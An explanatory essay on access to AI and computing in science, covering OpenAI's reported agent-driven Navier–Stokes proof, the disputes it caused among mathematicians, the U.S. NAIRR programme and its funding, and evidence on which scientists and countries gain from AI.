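The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can form a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to an internal model "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, the company's best public model at the time.

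OpenAI heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, so it set its new model to work on all the open ones. It ran many copies of the model as agents that could run code, search a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. First, about 100 agents took some 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them that solution and passed useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

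The agents also had human work to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. They had already shown how to build such a breakdown from an infinite series of layers, but only with a force not smooth enough to meet the prize's terms.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in the process of solving Navier–Stokes. The internal model had no public price, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a price of $50 per million output tokens for the public one. At that price:

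130,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $6.5 million

This figure excludes the cost of the text that the agents read, of training the model and of work on other problems. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, priced all 300 billion tokens of the wider effort at $15 million. OpenAI's actual cost may have been lower than either figure, because public prices normally include a profit. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the cost at several million dollars.

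Results that OpenAI published around the start of August cost far less. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the tokens needed to solve ten long-standing problems at roughly $2,000, at the rates of a cheaper public model. The wording suggests a total for all ten, though Willison read it as the price of each, and he noted that OpenAI did not disclose what it had spent on failed attempts. On either reading, Navier–Stokes cost more than 3,000 times as much as a typical result from the summer. Many mathematicians could find $2,000, but few could find $6.5 million, and in September outsiders could not buy access to the model that produced the Navier–Stokes result.

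### Competing with customers

The rumour OpenAI had heard was about two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster at New York University and Levent Alpöge at Anthropic. They had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and by 22 August they had a computer-checked proof about frictionless fluids with a force applied. They rushed out their papers after hearing that OpenAI knew of their progress, and Buckmaster called one of the papers "AI slop."

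Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex. OpenAI acknowledged that Buckmaster and Alpöge had been first with their result and said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen their work. It said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. The two proofs differ a good deal, which is evidence against copying. Still, Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* raises the question of what happens when a company that supplies scientists with research tools can also compete with them and spend far more.

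This is a risk of using a model on a company's machines, the second level of access. A mathematician who runs an open-weight model on her own computer avoids sending her drafts to a possible rival but has to accept a weaker model.

On the day of the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argued that AI has made so many problems easy to solve that promising problems are now the scarce resource, and that even a rumour that someone is working on one can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians may therefore stop sharing promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science.

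In *Mathematicians need to act*, a mathematician who writes as tasmin had described the same pressure in August. She had an idea for a proof that would take a person three to six months to write up. She was happy to tell colleagues, who would think it bad manners to take it from her, but she guessed that a frontier model could do the work for about $200. Nobody has yet measured whether mathematicians have become more secretive, but they have an incentive to, and the Navier–Stokes affair gave them a public example of the harm a leak can do.

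### The October release and the request to stop

By 21 September OpenAI's internal model had solved more than 100 open problems, and the company wanted advice on how to publish the solutions. It approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. They instead set up an independent, unpaid body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten.

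The group asked for more than OpenAI had sought. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other mathematicians can't use. If they continue, it asks them to publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken, the estimated cost, and the number of comparable problems the model failed to solve. It also asks them to pay for the work of understanding the proofs, but to do so through existing non-profit institutions and not direct the work themselves.

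OpenAI did not stop, and on 6 October it published 722 more manuscripts from the same model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it does not answer the request directly, but says that continuing to test internal models on mathematics is important for building better tools for scientists, and that it is working towards a responsible release of the model. Testing is a good reason to try some unsolved problems, since the answers to solved ones may be in a model's training data, but it is a weaker reason to try 4,000 of them before anyone else has the model.

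OpenAI did follow some of the group's other advice. It published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, promised to fund workshops, and revealed how many problems the model had tried. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of results, so the model made progress on roughly one problem in eleven. Nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent.

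The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's $200-a-month service. Lack of access to the model, rather than lack of computing power, therefore kept other mathematicians from finding most of these proofs. The advisory group warned of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field." Unlike the protein scientists, mathematicians cannot build a copy, because OpenAI has explained how it organised its agents but not how it trained the model.

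The Association for Human Mathematics, which wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI (AHM, 2026).

### What else mathematicians object to

Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026), a group of mathematicians and other scholars, had already raised the question of access in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which they published in June and the International Mathematical Union endorsed. They hold that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof. They warn that if universities start to reward work done with AI, researchers who lack the tools or refuse on principle to use them will lose out. They also object to companies that announce results by press release. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration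 to rein in AI use* gives the example of Google DeepMind, which announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof model had solved three hard competition problems. The peer-reviewed account of the model's methods appeared more than a year later.

Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia, argued in *A Modest Proposal* (2026) that anyone who publishes a proof found with AI should explain exactly how they used the AI, so that other mathematicians can adopt the method. He borrowed this rule from experimental science.

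Other objections would remain even if everyone had the best model. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration that Tao posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that solving a famous problem was always a means to understanding, and that a flood of hurried solutions could damage the slow process of explaining ideas to one another. Giving every mathematician a copy of OpenAI's model might increase the damage. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He noted that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb, and that mathematicians have learned to interpret such work together.

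### The case for optimism

OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof as a written argument and in Lean, but had not released the model that found it. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the result was correct.

Public proofs are the best argument that company discoveries can still open mathematics to more people. A proof is free to reuse, and mathematicians don't need a data centre to build on it. In May OpenAI published a disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about distances between points. By August other mathematicians had used ideas from the disproof in at least five papers, one of which refuted another well-known conjecture. Being able to read a result is the lowest level of access, but it is worth more in mathematics than in a science where the next step requires a laboratory.

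Computer checking also lets people trust a proof without trusting the company that found it, although a person must still confirm that the Lean statement means what mathematicians think it means. Many, but not all, of the October proofs came with a Lean version, and Constantin reports OpenAI's warning that some of the results without one could have issues.

Some mathematicians also expect cheap public models to help people outside the leading departments. An anonymous American mathematician argues this in Proofs and Prompts' *Could AI Help Mathematics Escape the Meritocracy Trap?* (2026). Doctoral students in famous departments can ask someone down the corridor to explain a technique or suggest a problem, while students elsewhere may have free access to the same papers but nobody to explain them. A chatbot can fill in the background, construct examples and answer elementary questions as often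 as they like, though they have to check what it tells them.

The essay also warns that richer groups could buy stronger models, and that hiring committees may expect more papers or give more weight to famous universities. But the help it describes does not require the best model. A student can use last year's model to understand a proof, but one who hopes to be first to solve a famous problem is competing with companies that have stronger models they have not yet released.

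## Public computing, and who gains from AI in science

Governments can fund computers that researchers outside the large companies can apply to use. This public compute could let more scientists run and modify models (the third level of access) and perhaps build their own (the fourth). In the United States, though, funding has fallen far short of the original plan, and most users of shared national computers work at universities that are already strong.

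### The plan for NAIRR and the pilot

In 2020 Congress ordered a plan for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and software, in three rounds two years apart to keep the machines current. An independent operator would need another $55–65 million a year. The task force wanted a system that could both serve many users and train very large models.

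NSF began a pilot in January 2024 without that budget. It combined computers that federal agencies already supported with donations from companies and non-profits. The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR Operations Center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The center will run one national website for users, train them, and coordinate the organisations that supply the computing.

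That is $7 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the task force wanted for operations and about what the tokens in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would cost at public prices. The award pays for coordination and support. NSF funds computers separately, including a large new facility in Texas that NAIRR's users will share. But Congress has not funded the task force's $2.25 billion programme. In its 2026 budget request, NSF still described the pilot as a proof of concept for a "potential fully operational NAIRR."

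### How a researcher gets computing time

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes how a university team could apply for computing to train, for example, a model that detects disease in medical images. The team writes a proposal of up to three pages, including a calculation of how much computing it needs and why. At least two reviewers assess it, and a committee with a representative from every supplier matches successful proposals to machines. The team hears within three months, waits another one to three weeks for access, and must finish within a year. It must work for an eligible organisation in the United States and make its results public.

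A team without the test runs to support such a calculation can request a small trial project and get an answer within two weeks. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can hide their proposals from the companies, which helps anyone wary of showing an idea to a possible rival.

Reviewers consider the team's experience and whether it can start at once. These criteria make sense when computing is scarce, but they favour groups that have had access before.

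In January 2026, the companies offering cloud computing through the NAIRR pilot included Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park, while OpenAI and Anthropic offered access to their models. Cloud offers from NVIDIA, Amazon and Google were "on pause." Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* describes a donation of one million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips, enough to run 114 chips for a year or to train OpenFold, the academic copy of AlphaFold 2, about 20 times. A donation of that size can help biologists substantially, but they cannot plan a ten-year research programme around donations that companies can pause.

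### One public system and one company's cluster

Vista, a public system in Texas that NAIRR's users share with others, has 608 H100-class chips. Dahan and colleagues list five public systems with such chips, which have 1,360 in total. Elon Musk's xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, about 164 times as many as Vista, and later expanded it. At its original size, Colossus could have used up Voltage Park's million GPU-hours in ten hours.

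Public laboratories used to influence the design of computers because they bought the first and largest ones. *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* (cloud4scieng, 2026) argues that laboratories can no longer do this, at least under current purchasing rules, because companies' AI data centres are far larger than even the fastest scientific machines.

Scientists don't always need a machine that large. DeepMind's training run for AlphaFold 2, for example, would fit on Vista. Current public compute is therefore enough to train new specialised models in fields with good data, but not a general model that competes with frontier models.

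### Money and law

Congress has still not passed a law establishing NAIRR. The pilot followed an executive order by President Biden and continued after President Trump revoked the order, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, and NSF is now making it permanent by administrative decision, which a later administration could reverse.

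The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), a bill that two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in April, would require NSF to establish NAIRR within a year. Universities, non-profits, government agencies and some small businesses could use it. NSF could charge fees but would have to keep a free tier. The bill does not specify a funding amount.

The House science committee passed its version of the CREATE AI Act 29–0 in June (MacKenzie, *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*). Agreement on NAIRR may not be enough to make it law, because a draft House framework would tie its legal basis to a much more disputed proposal to override states' AI laws (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

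NSF's budget is also uncertain. For the 2027 financial year, the White House proposed cutting it by 54.7%, according to Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). A House subcommittee instead recommended $7 billion, a fifth less than the previous year's $8.75 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). A law that established NAIRR without funding would leave it competing with every other NSF programme for a smaller budget.

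### The Genesis Mission, Britain and Europe

The Genesis Mission is the Trump administration's main programme for AI in science. An executive order of November 2025 told the Energy Department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI models and use them on a list of national challenges. The government chooses the broad problems, whereas NAIRR lets researchers bring their own questions. *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request* reports that the White House asked for $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, alongside a 13% cut to the Energy Department's science office.

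| Programme | Computing or money | Who can use it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | 1,360 H100-class chips in shared public systems, older chips and donations | Researchers and teachers at eligible US organisations | Pilot since January 2024; operations center funded in September 2026 |
| Genesis Mission (US) | $293 million for research projects; $1.2 billion requested for supercomputers | National laboratories and teams that win project funding | Call for projects opened in March 2026 |
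| AI Research Resource (UK) | 5,448 H100-class chips in Isambard-AI, plus a smaller system in Cambridge | UK researchers and smaller companies | Isambard-AI opened fully in July 2025 |
| AI Factories (EU) | 19 sites; the largest machine, JUPITER, has about 24,000 H100-class chips | European researchers, start-ups and other companies | All 19 sites chosen by October 2025 |
| RAISE (EU science programme) | €107 million for a pilot | European scientists who use or study AI | Pilot launched in November 2025 |

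In 2024 a new British government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. In 2025 it promised up to £750 million for Edinburgh after all, and said it would expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. The EU wants to go further and help companies build up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Each would have about as many chips as the original Colossus, but would come several years later and serve businesses as well as scientists.

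### What scientists do with more compute

The best evidence on what public compute does for science comes from Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*. They studied XSEDE, an NSF programme that shared out supercomputer time until 2022. A committee first judged how much computing each project needed, without knowing how much was available. When demand exceeded supply, a formula cut the awards. Two similar projects could therefore get different shares of what they needed because one had applied when the machines were busier. Boudou and McKeon measured:

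share received = computing awarded ÷ computing the committee judged necessary

Boudou and McKeon compared 711 projects, adjusting for the computing each one needed, its NSF funding, its field and its starting year. A project that received ten percentage points more of the computing it needed produced about 15% more papers. Researchers with more computing also chose newer and less popular topics, tried subjects they had not worked on before, and wrote broader papers. Their papers drew fewer citations but appeared in equally good journals, so Boudou and McKeon suspect that the lower citation counts reflect unusual topics rather than poor quality.

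This is good evidence that scarce computing makes scientists more cautious. It is less direct evidence about AI, because XSEDE served all of science and much of the work was simulation. The sample also excludes projects that published nothing and researchers who never applied.

Republic of Science's *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* uses the result to argue that governments should pay for more shared equipment of every kind. If AI makes hypotheses easy to produce, science is limited by the ability to test them, which takes microscopes, particle beams and laboratories as well as chips. Few universities can afford such equipment alone or use it full-time. AlphaFold, which depended on publicly funded measurements of proteins, supports this argument.

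### Who gains among scientists

Scientists who use AI do better in their careers than those who don't. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues used a language model to find AI-assisted research among 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.8 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier.

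Those figures probably overstate how much AI helped the scientists who used it. Ambitious scientists with good data, money and skilled colleagues are more likely to adopt AI, and they would publish more even without it. The study also covers decades of machine learning, so most of it concerns specialised methods rather than chatbots.

The same study found that AI-assisted research covered a 4.6% smaller range of topics and led to 22% less engagement among the scientists who followed it up. This is probably because AI works best where data is plentiful, which draws people towards questions that already have data. The finding is consistent with Boudou and McKeon, because more computing can let one researcher take a risk even while a popular method pulls the whole field towards the same problems. *AI and Supercomputing are Powering the Next Wave of Breakthrough Science* (2025) offers some support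 for the first effect. Among more than five million papers, those that combined AI with supercomputing were up to three times more likely to introduce something new, though scientists with access to a supercomputer aren't typical of scientists in general.

The strongest evidence that AI narrows gaps between scientists concerns language. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, Keigo Kusumegi, Xinyu Yang and colleagues (2025) searched about two million preprints for signs that a language model had helped write the abstracts, then compared authors' output before and after those signs first appeared. Output rose by about a third on a server used mainly by physicists and computer scientists, and by more than half on servers for biology and social science. It rose most, by 43% to 89%, among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom write in English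 as a second language.

Names are a crude guide to someone's first language, and more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. Among papers written with AI, those with more complex prose were less likely to be published, the reverse of the pattern in other papers. Still, a chemist in Seoul who used to pay an editor or spend weeks polishing her English can now put that money or time into chemistry. She needs only the second level of access for this.

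Another well-known finding, that AI helps the best scientists most, should not count as evidence. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported it in a 2024 paper about a materials laboratory. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the results and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Articles written before then still cite the paper.

Records of who uses shared computers are better evidence that strong institutions have an advantage. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up 71% of users of national computing systems between 2014 and 2023, and used about three-quarters of the computing time. This is partly because those universities employ more researchers, but they also have staff who help write proposals. The Energy Department gave teams about six weeks to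 meet the first deadline for its $293 million Genesis funding call, which is hard for a professor with a heavy teaching load and no such help.

Free computing would not remove all of these differences. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, in *Resource Democratization*, surveyed US AI researchers and found that these researchers worried more about shortages of skilled people and data than about compute. The main exceptions were those who already used a lot of compute. The survey predates today's largest models, and researchers may not report needing a computer they have never considered using. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, reach a compatible conclusion from an economic model in which better AI raises scientific output more when more scientists are expert in using it. If they are right, a small college could benefit as much from NAIRR's training courses as from its chips.

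### Who gains among countries

The differences between countries are much larger. University of Oxford researchers found AI data centres in only 32 countries, according to data The New York Times published in June 2025. American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work. Africa and South America had very few. A scientist in a country without one can rent computing over the internet, but usually pays in dollars and may not be allowed to send patients' records abroad.

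*AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) cites an estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI researchers have the computing they need for complex work, while the rest rely on limited free tools. It also cites a comparison in which an African researcher may wait six days to try a change to a model and see the result, compared with 30 minutes for a researcher in a rich country. Both figures are second-hand and describe AI researchers, who need more computing than most scientists.

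New computers would not quickly create new centres of AI research. In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) analysed 494,311 AI papers from 1990 to 2021, 60% of them from six countries. They treated two topics as related if the same people tended to write about both. Countries were more likely to become strong in topics related to those they were already strong in. A country with few AI specialists therefore has fewer strengths to build on, although the data end before chatbots made some of the skills easier to learn.

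In 2024 the United Nations' advisory body on AI recommended a global fund for computing, data and training, but the UN has little money to provide for it. In 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres suggested an initial target of $1–3 billion, and in February 2026 he was still asking donors for $3 billion. That is only slightly more than the US task force wanted for American researchers alone. The General Assembly has also created a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments, but neither supplies computers.

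Some countries have set up public computing programmes of their own. By late 2025 India's government had arranged access to about 38,000 GPUs for researchers and start-ups, at a subsidised price of less than a dollar an hour. Few poorer countries have India's budget or as many engineers.

Downloadable models help most when they are small. Lelapa AI, a South African company, released InkubaLM in 2024 for five African languages, including Swahili and isiZulu. With 0.4 billion parameters, it can run on an ordinary laptop, and a university can adapt it without a large grant. Most of the models that scientists adopted in the study by Trišović and colleagues were also small, so a modest laboratory can use AI for many scientific purposes.

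A university in Malawi can download one of the largest open models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, for free, but if the university lacks the servers to run it, its scientists would have to rent the model from a company abroad. In practice, they would have the second level of access but not the third.
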